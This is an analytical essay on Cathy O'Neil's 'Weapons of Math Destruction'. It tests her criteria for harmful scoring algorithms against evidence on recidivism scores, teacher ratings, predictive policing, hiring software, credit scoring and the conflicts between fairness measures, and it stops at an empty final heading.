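# Cathy O'Neil's "Weapons of Math Destruction" and the algorithmic-harms argument

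## What the book argues and how its three tests work

Cathy O'Neil's *Weapons of Math Destruction* (2016) is about the scoring systems that employers, lenders, schools and courts use to sort people. O'Neil argues that many of these systems harm the people they score, that the poor suffer most of the harm, and that few people object because the mathematics looks objective. She calls the worst of these systems weapons of math destruction, or WMDs.

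O'Neil wrote a doctoral thesis on algebraic number theory at Harvard, taught at Barnard College, and left for the hedge fund D. E. Shaw a little over a year before the 2008 crash. She later worked as a data scientist and joined Occupy Wall Street, the 2011 protest movement against economic inequality, where she ran weekly meetings on financial reform. The book's theme came from her work in online advertising. She told the Los Angeles Times in December 2016 that she had realised the targeting technology she was building helped for-profit colleges find vulnerable single black mothers and sell them courses that left them in debt.

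### Models, proxies and feedback loops

Chapter 1 defines a model as a simplified representation of some process, which somebody uses to predict or decide. It doesn't have to involve a computer. O'Neil's example is her mental model of her family's meals. The inputs are the ingredients, her energy and everyone's tastes, and the output is dinner. The model also has a definition of success, which for her includes health and for her children might mean ice cream at every meal. Whoever builds a model chooses what to leave out and what counts as success, which is why O'Neil calls models "opinions embedded in mathematics". She doesn't object to crude models as such, since a smoke alarm works with one variable.

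O'Neil uses baseball as her example of healthy modelling. Anyone can look up the home runs and strikeouts. The data (balls, strikes, hits) relate directly to what they are used to predict, and statisticians can check their predictions against a dozen or so new games a day. She explained on WNYC Studios' *Biased Algorithms, Biased World* that a team also learns of its mistake when it passes on a player who then does well elsewhere.

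People who model borrowers or job applicants rarely have data like that. A lender cannot know in advance who will repay, so it uses a proxy, a measurable stand-in such as a postcode or the way an applicant writes. An employer who turns away applicants with poor credit never finds out which of them would have been good workers. The rejection may even help make the prediction come true, because an applicant who stays out of work may miss payments, which lowers their credit score again. O'Neil calls this a feedback loop, a process in which a model's decisions help produce the data that seem to confirm it. Unlike the feedback in baseball, which exposes a model's errors, this loop hides them.

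### The tests applied to a prison questionnaire

In Chapter 1, O'Neil asks whether a model is opaque, or even invisible, to the people it scores, whether it works against their interests, and whether it can grow to cover very large numbers of them. She calls these three tests opacity, damage and scale, and applies them to the Level of Service Inventory–Revised (LSI-R), a tool from the 1990s that estimates whether a convicted person will offend again. The tool has 54 items, according to its publisher, MHS. The ten subscales in Idaho's *LSI-R Scoring Guide* (2015) include criminal history, finances, accommodation, family and companions. The total points determine a rating of low, medium or high risk.

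To illustrate opacity, O'Neil describes prison officials who do not explain the purpose of the LSI-R's questions, since prisoners who understood it would answer like model citizens. The prisoners do not learn their scores either. She says prisoners fill in the questionnaire themselves, but the tool requires an interview, according to *Level of Service Inventory-Revised (LSI-R)*, a profile from the US Justice Department's Bureau of Justice Assistance.

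O'Neil bases her case on damage on the questions in the LSI-R. The number of prior convictions is plainly relevant, but the questionnaire also covers a person's first involvement with the police and whether friends and relatives have criminal records. Two men who have behaved alike will answer differently if one grew up in a quiet suburb and the other on a heavily policed street. O'Neil cites figures from the New York Civil Liberties Union showing that black and Latino males aged 14 to 24 made up 4.7 per cent of the city's population but 40.6 per cent of stop-and-frisk checks, and that more than nine in ten of the people stopped were innocent. The questionnaire leaves out race, but answers like these largely stand in for it. She argues that no judge would let a prosecutor hold a brother's record against a defendant, so it is unreasonable to give such answers any weight.

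O'Neil's endnotes list 24 states that used the LSI-R, including states such as Rhode Island, where officials used the scores only to choose prisoners for programmes to reduce reoffending. The use she calls unjust is sentencing, and sources differ on how many states use risk scores for that. Citing the law professor Sonja Starr, O'Neil writes that courts in 24 states have used recidivism models of some kind. *Automated Justice* (Raher, 2017), a review for the Prison Policy Initiative, repeats a count by the news organisation ProPublica of nine states that used risk scores in sentencing.

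The difference matters because of the loop she describes. A man with a high score gets a longer sentence, spends more years among criminals, returns to the same poor neighbourhood with a record, struggles to find work and offends again. His new offence then looks like a correct prediction. This loop depends on the score lengthening the sentence. Indiana is on O'Neil's list, but its Supreme Court had ruled against using scores to set a sentence's length six years before the book came out. In *J.S. v. State*, Justice Dickson (2010) refused to let a defendant use his low LSI-R score to win a shorter term, because such scores are neither aggravating nor mitigating circumstances in fixing that length. Judges could still consider them when deciding whether to suspend all or part of a sentence, as The Indiana Lawyer's *Justices say sentencing scores can be used* reported of the companion case. A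 suspended sentence keeps a person out of prison, so scores could still affect who was imprisoned, but the loop in Indiana was narrower than the one in the book.

### Why the poor

O'Neil argues in four steps that big data increases inequality. First, automated scoring is cheap and works in bulk, so it suits institutions that must judge many people on little money. Second, better-off people deal with such institutions less often. An expensive law firm or private school relies on recommendations and interviews, while a fast-food chain or a struggling school district relies on them much less. In her phrase, the privileged are "processed more by people, the masses by machines". Third, the proxies that modellers use, such as postcodes, credit histories and the records of a person's friends, tend to track poverty. Finally, a low score makes a person poorer, through a lost job, a more expensive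 loan or a longer sentence, and so worsens the circumstances that the next score will measure.

The steps about cost and privilege establish who is judged by a machine, but not that a poor applicant fares worse with the machine than with a hurried manager. That claim depends on the proxies and the feedback loop. In a mostly sympathetic review, *Cathy O'Neil's Weapons of Math Destruction*, the economist Jason Collins (2017) challenges the argument about proxies. He points out that almost anything that predicts repayment will correlate with membership of some group, and that a finer proxy also lets in people whom a cruder one would have kept out. His example from the book is ZestFinance, a payday lender that used details as small as correct capitalisation on the application form and typically charged 60 per cent less than the industry standard. Collins asks about the borrowers who got the cheapest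 loans, a group O'Neil gives less attention than those who paid more because they spelled badly.

He objects less to the loop argument, and in fact he strengthens it. Suppose analysts update a model to separate the effect of a long sentence from the character of the person who served it. The model is now more accurate, but that person still scores badly next time because prison itself has made him more likely to reoffend.

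### How much work each test does

O'Neil applies her definition loosely, as she admits at the end of chapter 1. Some prisoners can see their risk scores, but she still calls the model opaque because they cannot see how their answers produced the number. She also counts a couple of models that are not yet large, because they could grow. Some people benefit from WMDs by getting into Harvard or receiving a cheap loan or a shorter jail term, but she replies that the point is "that so many suffer".

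Because opacity is a matter of degree and scale a matter of potential, whether a model counts as a WMD depends mostly on damage. In Loyola University Chicago's review of *Weapons of Math Destruction*, the philosopher Owen King writes that a hidden, widespread model becomes a WMD simply when damage follows. The damage comes in many kinds and is mostly accidental, which makes "weapon" a slightly misleading word. King blames the subject for this more than the definition, and he values the book for its range of cases. Still, a definition that depends so heavily on harm cannot be used to predict which systems will be harmful. It can also be applied very broadly. In the same Los Angeles Times interview, O'Neil put political polls on the list and said she wanted none at all, however accurate, because voters who think the result is certain may stay home.

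O'Neil also restated the tests for the newspaper as a rule. If a system is both widespread and secret, it "had better be obviously not destructive". If it is widespread and could do serious harm, its owners must make it transparent. Her example was AURA, a tool that Los Angeles was exploring to score children's risk of abuse. It had scale and a secret formula, but O'Neil, who said she had been abused as a child, thought it might well do good. She wanted to know how the scores were produced and how social workers used them. On this reading, opacity and scale are reasons to inspect a system for damage, which seems to me the sounder way to use the tests.

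O'Neil gives a small example to suggest that opacity is itself a harm, and not only a way of hiding one. An usher at an open-air concert bars you from the front ten rows, and you resent it until you hear that the seats are for people in wheelchairs. You still can't sit there, but you no longer feel wronged. She also holds that workers have a right to know how their employers judge them. For the LSI-R, though, secrecy is the lesser complaint, because her objection to the questions about family would still apply if officials published every weight. Publication might also make the model easier to game, a risk she plays down. She told the newspaper that people can only game a weak model, yet by her own account prisoners game the LSI-R as soon as they know what it is for.

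Scale increases the number of victims and also leaves them with fewer alternatives. O'Neil said on 99% Invisible's *The Age of the Algorithm* that one design mistake becomes unfair to a whole population. Collins explains that a good borrower whom one lender misjudges can try another when lenders judge differently, but if they all buy the same score, the rest will make the same mistake.

### Compared with whom?

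Judges and managers are also opaque. They cannot always explain their decisions, and they, too, seldom learn that a borrower they refused would have repaid. Collins complains that O'Neil counts the errors of algorithms but leaves out those of the people they replaced. He also disputes her point about the courtroom, arguing that family and upbringing may be inadmissible on the question of guilt but are central to sentencing, so perhaps her quarrel is with criminal justice in general. He is right about the procedure, but a hard childhood usually comes up at sentencing as a reason for leniency, whereas the LSI-R counts similar facts as risk.

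The best-known evidence in favour of algorithms comes from bail decisions. Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, trained an algorithm to predict which defendants would fail to appear in court if a judge released them. Nobody can observe what a jailed defendant would have done, and the employer in O'Neil's example faces the same problem. The researchers partly addressed this by using the random assignment of cases to strict and lenient judges, then tested a range of assumptions about the defendants whom even lenient judges jailed. In their simulations, the algorithm's choices could cut crime (mostly failures to appear) by up to 24.7 per cent, or cut jailing by up to 41.9 per cent.

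Judges consistently gave too much weight to the current charge and too little to the prior record, so they jailed low-risk people on serious charges and released high-risk people on minor ones. *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2019) applies this result to a city that jails about 50,000 people a year and estimates that some 20,000 fewer would go to jail, and that most of those spared would be black or Hispanic. This is a serious problem for anyone who treats the human decision as the safe default.

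The bail results offer less support for the tools O'Neil wrote about, because they came from a purpose-built machine-learning algorithm run in a simulation. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on algorithms and judges, found mixed results elsewhere. One study of the Public Safety Assessment, a simple pretrial score, found that it made more errors than unaided judges and that its cash bail recommendations were needlessly harsh. In the larger studies of sentencing tools, predictive accuracy ranged from 0.57 to 0.75, where 0.5 is a coin toss and 1 is perfect. Those studies often count a new arrest as reoffending, which is a proxy in O'Neil's sense because arrests reflect where the police are as well as who commits crimes.

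Showing judges a risk score may not change much either. In the first randomised field trial, with 1,891 cases, judges followed the Public Safety Assessment 70 per cent of the time, and their error rates did not differ significantly from those of judges without it. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that such tools have so far had modest effects at most on pretrial and sentencing decisions. That is disappointing for reformers who expected the gains in the bail study. It also weakens O'Neil's argument about a feedback loop, which depends on scores changing sentences substantially.

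In Chapter 1, O'Neil grants that recidivism models improve on unaided judges "by many measures" because they make sentences more consistent, less subject to a judge's moods, and shorter on average. Later in 2016 she said that an auditor might find an algorithm racist and still better than the status quo. She went further in July 2026 on SuperDataScience's *Weapons of Math Destruction, Ten Years On*. Asked whether people hold AI to a higher standard than humans, she said she was in favour of measuring both. She argued that before an institution automates a decision, it should run the human and computer versions in parallel, which forces it to settle what a good decision is. She said Washington's school district had skipped that step with its teacher scores because nobody could agree on what a good decision was.

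This answers Collins's complaint about the benchmark and would have made the 2016 book stronger, but it does not settle the argument over the LSI-R. Even if a parallel test showed that questions about a prisoner's brother improve the forecast, O'Neil would still say that the brother should not affect the prisoner's sentence.

In the same interview, the host asked whether more powerful AI called for a sequel. O'Neil said that algorithms are terrifying when they are secret, when no one in particular is responsible for checking results and answering for mistakes, and when people can't opt out. Complexity had never been the reason, she said. Such systems "could be flow charts", and the recidivism scores that frightened her most were sometimes just questionnaires with the points added up. Research supports that last point. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found that most risk tools in use rest on older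 statistical methods, and they could identify only one court or parole system that had used advanced machine learning, the parole board in Pennsylvania.

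## How the tests fare on teachers, policing, hiring and credit

### Teachers

The first case in O'Neil's book is the Washington teacher scores, which she says the district never compared with its old evaluations. In 2009 the city's schools chancellor, Michelle Rhee, introduced a rating system called IMPACT. At the end of the 2010–11 school year the district dismissed 206 teachers with low ratings. One was Sarah Wysocki, a fifth-grade teacher whose principal and pupils' parents thought highly of her. Half of her rating came from a value-added model built by a consultancy, Mathematica Policy Research. The model estimated how much a teacher raised pupils' test scores beyond what their earlier scores and circumstances would predict.

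Wysocki suspected that cheating had lowered her score. Many of her pupils came from a school where 29 per cent had reached an advanced reading level, five times the district average, yet she found many struggled with simple sentences. Newspapers later reported high rates of erasures on the tests at 41 schools, including that one. If teachers there had corrected the answers, her pupils would have started the year with inflated scores and then appeared to decline in her class. A district official called the erasures "suggestive" but said the district had treated her fairly.

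O'Neil also objects to the sample size, calling it "statistically unsound, even laughable" to judge a teacher on 25 or 30 pupils. Suppose, as an invented example, that pupils' gains have a standard deviation of 0.8, teachers' true effects have a standard deviation of 0.15, and a class has 25 pupils. The sampling error in the class average is 0.8 divided by the square root of 25, or 0.16. The noise variance is then 0.16², or 0.0256, and the true variance is 0.15², or 0.0225, so noise accounts for about 53 per cent of the variation in teachers' scores.

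That is a lot of noise for a decision about somebody's job. But the example doesn't support O'Neil's claim on SuperDataScience that the model is "a random number generator pretty much". The correlation between score and true effect would be about 0.68, compared with zero for a random number generator. If the errors follow a bell curve, a teacher who scores at the fifth percentile has roughly a 6 per cent chance of being better than average. Three years of data would cut the share of noise to about 28 per cent. Larger samples don't remove the error caused by cheating, however. If five of the 25 pupils arrive with scores inflated by 0.8, the class's average gain drops by 0.16, as much as the sampling error.

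The main defence of value-added scores comes from Raj Chetty, John Friedman and Jonah Rockoff, who linked school and tax records for more than a million children in *Measuring the Impacts of Teachers* (2014). When a high-scoring teacher moved to a new school or grade, test scores there rose by about as much as the model predicted. Pupils of high-scoring teachers were also more likely to go to college and earned more as adults. Jesse Rothstein disputed the first result in a 2017 comment, arguing that the teachers' moves coincided with changes in pupils' preparation. Chetty, Friedman and Rockoff themselves warned that high stakes could encourage cheating or teaching to the test, which would make the scores less informative, and Wysocki thought something like this had happened to her.

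In *Incentives, Selection, and Teacher Performance* (2015), Thomas Dee and James Wyckoff compared teachers whose IMPACT ratings fell just above and just below the cut-off for a threat of dismissal. The threat raised voluntary departures by 11 percentage points and improved the later ratings of those who stayed. Those teachers might only have learned to please the system, so a follow-up by Melinda Adnot and colleagues (2017) looked at pupils' achievement instead. When low-rated teachers left, achievement rose by 0.14 standard deviations in reading and 0.21 in mathematics. The district could therefore learn whether its dismissals were right, at least on average, although O'Neil had written that it never could. These results don't show whether it was right about Wysocki.

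These studies support the whole package, which included classroom observations, more than the model itself, because only a minority of teachers, those in tested subjects and grades, had individual value-added scores. For the same reason, O'Neil goes too far when she writes that Mathematica's system labelled all 206 teachers as failures.

Her complaint about opacity did better in court. Houston's school district used a value-added model from the software company SAS, which kept its calculations secret. In 2017 a federal magistrate judge, Stephen Smith, let the teachers' due process claim go forward because they had no meaningful way to check their scores. He rejected their argument that the model was too irrational for a public employer to use. The district settled that year and agreed not to dismiss teachers over scores they could not verify. Value-added models therefore meet the tests of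 opacity and scale. They also damage some good teachers, but the IMPACT results mean a critic has to weigh that damage against gains for pupils in the poor schools O'Neil wants to protect.

### Policing

In chapter 5 O'Neil describes Reading, Pennsylvania, a poor city that had cut 45 police officers. In 2013 its police chief bought PredPol, a program that used the type, place and time of past crimes to predict where the next ones would happen. The program showed its predictions as squares on a map, each about the size of two football fields, and officers patrolled those squares when they could. A year later the chief announced that burglaries had fallen by 23 per cent.

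O'Neil accepts that a program like PredPol can be useful, and notes that it targets places instead of individuals. Her objection depends on which crimes the police enter. Victims usually report burglaries and assaults, wherever the patrols are. Vagrancy, aggressive begging and minor drug offences often go unrecorded unless an officer is there to see them. If a department includes these nuisance offences, patrols produce more records of them, and the program then directs more patrols to the same places. She calls PredPol "a do-it-yourself WMD" because each department chooses whether to include them.

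In a simple example of the loop, two districts have equal crime, but past policing has left 60 recorded offences in one and 40 in the other. Patrols always go to the district with the higher count and record five offences a day. After ten days the counts are 110 and 40, and the first district's share of recorded offences has risen from 60 to 73 per cent, although nobody's behaviour has changed.

The result depends on how the department assigns patrols, and even more on which data the model uses. If the department divides its patrols in proportion to the counts, they record three offences a day in one district and two in the other. The counts reach 90 and 60, so the original bias persists without growing. If the model counts only crimes that victims report, at five a day in each district, the totals are 110 and 90 and the bias starts to shrink. O'Neil would therefore exclude nuisance crimes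 from the data, even if the model then predicted serious crime somewhat less accurately. However, victims in some neighbourhoods are less willing to call the police, so reported crime isn't a neutral measure either.

In *To Predict and Serve?* (2016), Kristian Lum and William Isaac ran PredPol's published algorithm on Oakland's drug crime records and compared the results with survey-based estimates of where drug users lived. Drug use was spread fairly widely, but the algorithm kept choosing the mostly poor, non-white areas where the police had already made many arrests. It would have targeted black residents at about twice the rate of white ones. When the researchers assumed that extra patrols would find 20 per cent more crime in the chosen areas, the algorithm predicted crime there with increasing confidence. This is good evidence that a feedback loop can happen. But PredPol said it did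 not use drug offences in its predictions, so the study shows what the algorithm would do with data the company advised against using.

P. Jeffrey Brantingham, a co-founder of PredPol, ran a field trial in Los Angeles with Matthew Valasik and George Mohler. *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (2018) compared days when officers followed the algorithm's map with days when they followed one drawn by human analysts. The proportion of arrests from each racial group did not differ significantly. Two of the three researchers had a stake in the company, but the random assignment of days is a strength. The trial also compared the algorithm only with existing practice, so if the analysts' maps already sent officers to over-policed areas, it would not detect an algorithm that did the same.

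The evidence on how well the program predicted crime is mixed. A trial by Mohler, Brantingham and colleagues (2015) found that the algorithm predicted between 1.4 and 2.2 times as much crime as a dedicated analyst, and that patrols based on it reduced crime by 7.4 per cent. The news organisation The Markup checked 23,631 of the 2018 predictions for Plainfield, New Jersey, against police reports and found fewer than 100 matches (*Predictive Policing Software Terrible at Predicting Crimes*, 2023). The hit rate was below half a per cent, though few crimes happen in any small square during one shift, and the rate for squares picked at random might be lower still. Even so, an officer would have had to visit more than 200 squares for each match.

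Los Angeles stopped using PredPol in 2020. The company renamed itself Geolitica in 2021 and closed at the end of 2023, and SoundThinking, which makes the ShotSpotter gunshot detector, took over some of its staff and patents. PredPol had the scale of a WMD, and people in the squares it flagged could not know why a patrol car kept returning. The evidence of damage is weaker than for the teachers because nobody has measured how much the feedback loop added to existing uneven policing.

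### Hiring

In chapter 6, O'Neil tells the story of Kyle Behm, who had taken time away from university to get treatment for bipolar disorder. When he was well enough to study again, he applied for a minimum-wage job at a Kroger supermarket, and a friend there told him that the personality test had "red-lighted" him. The test came from Kronos, a workforce-management company, and Behm recognised the style of its questions from a test he had taken in hospital. He applied to other companies, was given the same test, and got no offers. His father, a lawyer, notified seven companies that he planned a class action. He could argue that the test was in effect a medical exam, which the Americans with Disabilities Act does not let employers use to screen applicants. The case was pending when O'Neil wrote, and no court seems to have decided since then whether the Kronos test counts as a medical exam.

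O'Neil doubts that personality tests even help employers. She cites an analysis by the business professor Frank Schmidt, who found them only a third as predictive of job performance as cognitive exams. She overstates the ruling in *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971) when she writes that the Supreme Court made intelligence tests for hiring illegal. The Court prohibited tests that disproportionately excluded a racial group unless the employer could show that they were related to the job. People who challenge hiring software now rely on this rule, known as disparate impact, because it does not require proof that anyone meant to discriminate.

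Behm faced the same problem that Collins described for lenders who all buy one score. Suppose each of ten employers has a 30 per cent chance of wrongly rejecting a good applicant. The chance that all ten reject her is about six in a million if their mistakes are independent, but 30 per cent if they all use the same test with the same pass mark. Real employers fall somewhere between, because their prejudices overlap and they set different pass marks. Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, used a mathematical model to show that employers can lose too, because a shared algorithm may be more accurate than any one firm's own judgement and still leave the firms with worse hires overall once they all adopt it.

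*Mobley v. Workday*, a lawsuit in federal court in California, could test this argument on a much larger scale. Derek Mobley, a black, disabled man over 40, sent more than 100 applications to companies that used Workday's hiring platform, and every one failed (Lada, Neal and colleagues, *Federal Court Allows Collective Action Lawsuit Over Alleged AI Hiring Bias*, 2025). He sued Workday in February 2023. The court partly answered a question raised by Behm's case, whether the employer or the supplier of the test would be liable. It held that Workday could count as the employers' "agent", because they had plausibly handed it the work of rejecting and advancing candidates, but that it was not an employment agency (Akin Gump, *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed*, 2026).

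In May 2025 the court let Mobley notify other applicants aged 40 or over that they could join his age claim. He had to meet only a "low bar" of proof, Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) noted. HR Dive reported that Workday then argued in January 2026 that the federal age law does not protect job applicants from disparate impact, a position two federal appeals courts have taken. The age claim is still pending. In June Judge Rita Lin also let claims under California law proceed. Workday had objected that this law did not cover people outside California applying for jobs outside the state, but she found that it could apply to conduct at the company's California headquarters, according to People of Color in Tech's *California Judge Allows Discrimination Claims To Proceed* (2026).

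More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim, and the plaintiffs want nationwide classes for race, sex, age and disability that could include millions. On 10 November 2026 Workday asked Lin to refuse those classes and break up the age group. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises the two filings. Workday argues that its customers make the hiring decisions, that each customer chooses whether to switch on the disputed features, and that for most of the 15,000 there is "no evidence" that its AI scored them. It adds that applicants described the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had enabled a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not. That comparison proves little, because most job applications end in rejection or silence. A more relevant test is whether older applicants did worse at the 112, but the plaintiffs'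 expert did not analyse age because the data Workday and others handed over did not include it.

O'Neil described this difficulty on SuperDataScience. A woman rejected by a biased system may have been a weak candidate anyway, so she can hardly prove that the bias cost her the job. But an analyst with data on everyone, O'Neil said, can show that the system is biased. Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027. No court has yet found that Workday's software discriminates. The case does support O'Neil's argument about opacity, since thousands of people have joined it without being able to tell whether the software ever scored them.

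### Credit

In chapter 8, O'Neil treats the ordinary credit report as a fairly good source of data, because it records what a person has done with borrowed money and because the law lets people see and correct it. She contrasts it with what she calls e-scores, unregulated ratings that companies assemble from proxies such as a person's postcode. She writes that a lender using an e-score is asking "How have people like you behaved in the past?" when it should be asking about the individual applicant.

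Regulated credit reporting has failures too. O'Neil cites a finding by the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, that 5 per cent of consumers had an error on a credit report serious enough to raise their borrowing costs. But regulation makes some abuses visible. In 2009 American Express cut some customers' spending limits and told them that people who shopped at the same places tended to repay badly. Customers learned the reason only because the company had to explain its decision by letter. After the press reported this, American Express said it would stop linking shops to risk. The makers of e-scores have no such duty to explain, so their scores easily meet O'Neil's test for opacity. Secrecy also makes it hard for outside researchers to measure how the scores affect people.

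O'Neil is most critical of employers who use credit reports to judge job applicants. Nearly half of American employers did so, according to a survey she cites. She objects that losing a job can damage a person's credit, which then makes it harder to find work. She argues that this cycle does more harm to black and Hispanic households, because white households held about ten times as much wealth and could more easily keep up payments through a bad year. She approves of the bans on the practice that ten states had passed by the time she wrote.

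Later research supports only half of this loop. Will Dobbie and colleagues (2020), in *Bad Credit, No Problem?*, used the fact that credit bureaus delete one type of bankruptcy from people's reports after seven years and another after ten. Once the bankruptcy was deleted, people's credit scores jumped and they borrowed more. Their employment and earnings did not change, and the estimate was precise enough to rule out a sizeable effect. Former bankrupts may not be typical of people with poor credit, and some individuals surely do lose jobs because of credit checks. But if credit checks created a poverty trap on the scale O'Neil describes, the study should have found some sign of it.

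Bans on employer credit checks have also disappointed. Robert Clifford and Daniel Shoag found in *No More Credit Score* (2016) that the bans raised employment in areas with low credit scores, as O'Neil would hope. But employers then asked for more education and experience instead, and black workers ended up relatively worse off. In *Credit Reports as Résumés* (2016), Alexander Bartik and Scott Nelson estimated that the bans cut the rate at which black job-seekers found work by 7 to 16 per cent. Removing a bad proxy does not help much if employers replace it with a worse one. O'Neil advises leaving some data "uncrunched", but she needs to explain what employers will use instead.

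Automation had the best chance of reducing discrimination in lending itself, where it removes the loan officer. *Consumer-Lending Discrimination in the FinTech Era* (Robert Bartlett and colleagues, 2022) compared mortgage rates for borrowers who posed the same risk to the lender. Black and Latino borrowers paid a total of over $450 million a year more. On loans backed by the government-sponsored mortgage companies, the gap was about as large at highly automated online lenders as at traditional ones. On loans insured by the Federal Housing Administration, which serves many buyers with small deposits, the online lenders' gap was smaller in some periods. Even without a loan officer, an algorithm can charge more to people who are less likely to shop around.

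More sophisticated models don't necessarily help. Andreas Fuster and colleagues (2022), in *Predictably Unequal?*, found that replacing a simpler statistical model of mortgage default with machine learning would benefit black and Hispanic borrowers less than others. Donald Bowen and colleagues (2024) gave language models real mortgage applications and varied only the applicant's race and credit score. The models recommended more refusals and higher interest rates for black applicants than for otherwise identical white applicants, and the gaps were largest when credit scores were low. Telling the models to make unbiased decisions eliminated the approval gap but only reduced the interest-rate gap.

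## The book's part in fairness research, audits and law

Others had written about secret scores before O'Neil. In *The Black Box Society* (2015), the law professor Frank Pasquale argued that search engines, banks and credit bureaus collect more and more information about people while hiding how they use it. Cynthia Dwork and other computer scientists had proposed a mathematical definition of fair classification in 2012, and a yearly workshop on fairness in machine learning began in 2014. O'Neil covered prisoners, teachers, borrowers and job applicants in one argument, and wrote it for general readers.

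ProPublica published the best-known investigation of a risk score in May 2016, four months before the book came out. The next day O'Neil discussed it in *ProPublica report* (2016), a post on her blog mathbabe. The copy of the post on the website of ORCAA, the firm she later founded, mentions that her forthcoming book covered the same class of model, so the two projects ran in parallel.

Two widely read books followed in 2018. Virginia Eubanks's *Automating Inequality* examined welfare claims in Indiana, housing for homeless people in Los Angeles and child protection in Pittsburgh. Safiya Noble's *Algorithms of Oppression* showed that Google searches for "black girls" had returned pornography. Both are similar in spirit to O'Neil's book, but Noble had been publishing on search engines since 2012, so the order of publication is weak evidence of who influenced whom.

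Other evidence of the book's reach is firmer. The National Book Foundation longlisted it for its 2016 award, and the Mathematical Association of America gave it the Euler Book Prize in 2019. The book caused "quite a stir in the analytics community", according to *Weapons of mass instruction* (2017), from INFORMS, the field's professional society. In November 2023 O'Neil submitted a statement, *Dealing with High Impact AI* (2023), to the US Senate's AI Insight Forum. Slides on a California legislature website, *Algorithm Audits* (2025), use two methods that her firm promotes. This evidence shows that lawmakers and analysts heard her, but not that any of them wrote a law because of her.

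O'Neil clashed with academics over whether they were studying algorithms. In a New York Times article, *The Ivory Tower Can't Keep Ignoring Tech* (2017), she wrote that academics had been "asleep at the wheel" while lawmakers badly needed someone to explain algorithms to them, and that there was "essentially no distinct field of academic study" on the subject. The philosopher Samir Chopra replied in *Contra Cathy O'Neil, The 'Ivory Tower' Does Not 'Ignore Tech'* (2017) that there was such a field, called science and technology studies. The editor of one of the field's journals wrote on O'Neil's blog that he had already published a special issue on algorithms.

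Computer scientists objected too. In *CCC Responds to New York Times Article*, Mynatt, Zorn and colleagues (2017) pointed to differential privacy, a mathematical technique that limits what anyone can learn about one person from data about a group. This was odd evidence, because O'Neil's complaint was mostly about unfairness, and they described work on defining fairness as "early efforts" in the same post. O'Neil replied to critics on mathbabe that she regretted leaving out the people in the field, and that her main target was university administrations that sidelined them. That claim is easier to defend than the one she had published, since the research did exist. Some of it would soon complicate her own argument.

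### When measures of fairness conflict

ProPublica investigated COMPAS, a commercial risk score that Broward County, Florida, used mainly in deciding whom to release before trial. Its *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes how reporters matched the scores to later arrests. Among defendants who were not arrested again within two years, COMPAS had rated 45 per cent of black defendants and 23 per cent of white defendants as medium or high risk. Among those who were arrested again, it had rated 28 per cent of black defendants and 48 per cent of white defendants as low risk.

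Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, preferred another measure, the share of flagged defendants who went on to reoffend. By ProPublica's own count, the shares were similar, at 63 per cent for black defendants and 59 per cent for white ones. Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp also defended COMPAS in *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, arguing that a given score meant the same likelihood of reoffending for either race.

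ProPublica made a mistake with the data. It kept some reoffenders who should have been dropped because they had not been followed for a full two years. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, calculated that this raised the overall reoffending rate from 36.2 to 45.1 per cent. But correcting the mistake hardly changed the false positive and false negative rates, so the central finding held. ProPublica also cites a 2006 study that found a similar racial disparity in the LSI-R, the questionnaire in O'Neil's first chapter. In that study of 532 men on work release, the questionnaire wrongly classed 42.7 per cent of the African Americans as high risk, compared with 27.7 per cent of the white men.

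Both sides had their sums roughly right, and Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, explained how that could be. Her equation links four quantities within any group:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

Here p is the share of the group who reoffend. PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of flagged people who reoffend. FNR, the false negative rate, is the share of reoffenders the tool misses. FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of non-reoffenders it flags.

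A tool might perform equally well on two measures for two groups of 1,000 people. In each group, 60 per cent of those it flags reoffend, and it misses 30 per cent of reoffenders. In the first group, 500 people reoffend and the tool catches 350 of them. Since those 350 are 60 per cent of everyone it flags, it flags about 583 people, 233 of them wrongly, or 47 per cent of the 500 who do not reoffend. In the second group, 300 people reoffend and the tool catches 210. It flags 350 people, 140 of them wrongly, or 20 per cent of the 700 who do not reoffend. Someone who does not reoffend is therefore more than twice as likely to be flagged in the first group, although the tool's designer has treated the two groups no differently.

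In the Broward data, 51 per cent of black defendants and 39 per cent of white defendants reoffended, so some imbalance was unavoidable once a flag meant the same for both groups. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores that are probabilities. Three reasonable conditions of fairness can hold together only if the groups reoffend at the same rate or prediction is perfect. Their proof covers a human judge's estimates as well as a computer's. These papers responded to ProPublica more than to O'Neil. Chouldechova cites ProPublica's investigation but not the book, and the Kleinberg paper appeared in the same month as the book.

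A designer can still choose which measure to give up. Chouldechova found that COMPAS would have to miss about 70 per cent of black reoffenders to bring black defendants' false positive rate down to the white rate while keeping a flag equally predictive for both races. She thought it better in some cases to let a flag's predictive value differ slightly between races, for instance by setting a different cut-off for each. Lawyers would probably object that this treats defendants differently because of their race.

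An unequal result on one measure isn't enough to show that a model fails O'Neil's damage test. When groups reoffend at different rates, any imperfect score will fail some measure of fairness, so a critic has to say which kind of error does the harm. That depends on how officials use the score, and the same questionnaire could pass the test in one state and fail it in another. If a high score keeps people in jail, a high false positive rate among black defendants is a serious objection. If a high score gets prisoners a place on a rehabilitation programme, as it did in Rhode Island, the people who lose out are those wrongly rated low.

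The equation also takes the reoffending rates as given, although courts actually record arrests. Chouldechova notes that police cleared only 46 per cent of violent crimes and 19.4 per cent of property crimes in the FBI's figures. If police catch black offenders more often than white ones, the gap between 51 and 39 per cent partly reflects policing, and both sides' measures of COMPAS could mislead. This is O'Neil's complaint about proxies, and choosing between fairness formulas does not resolve it.

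### From criticism to auditing

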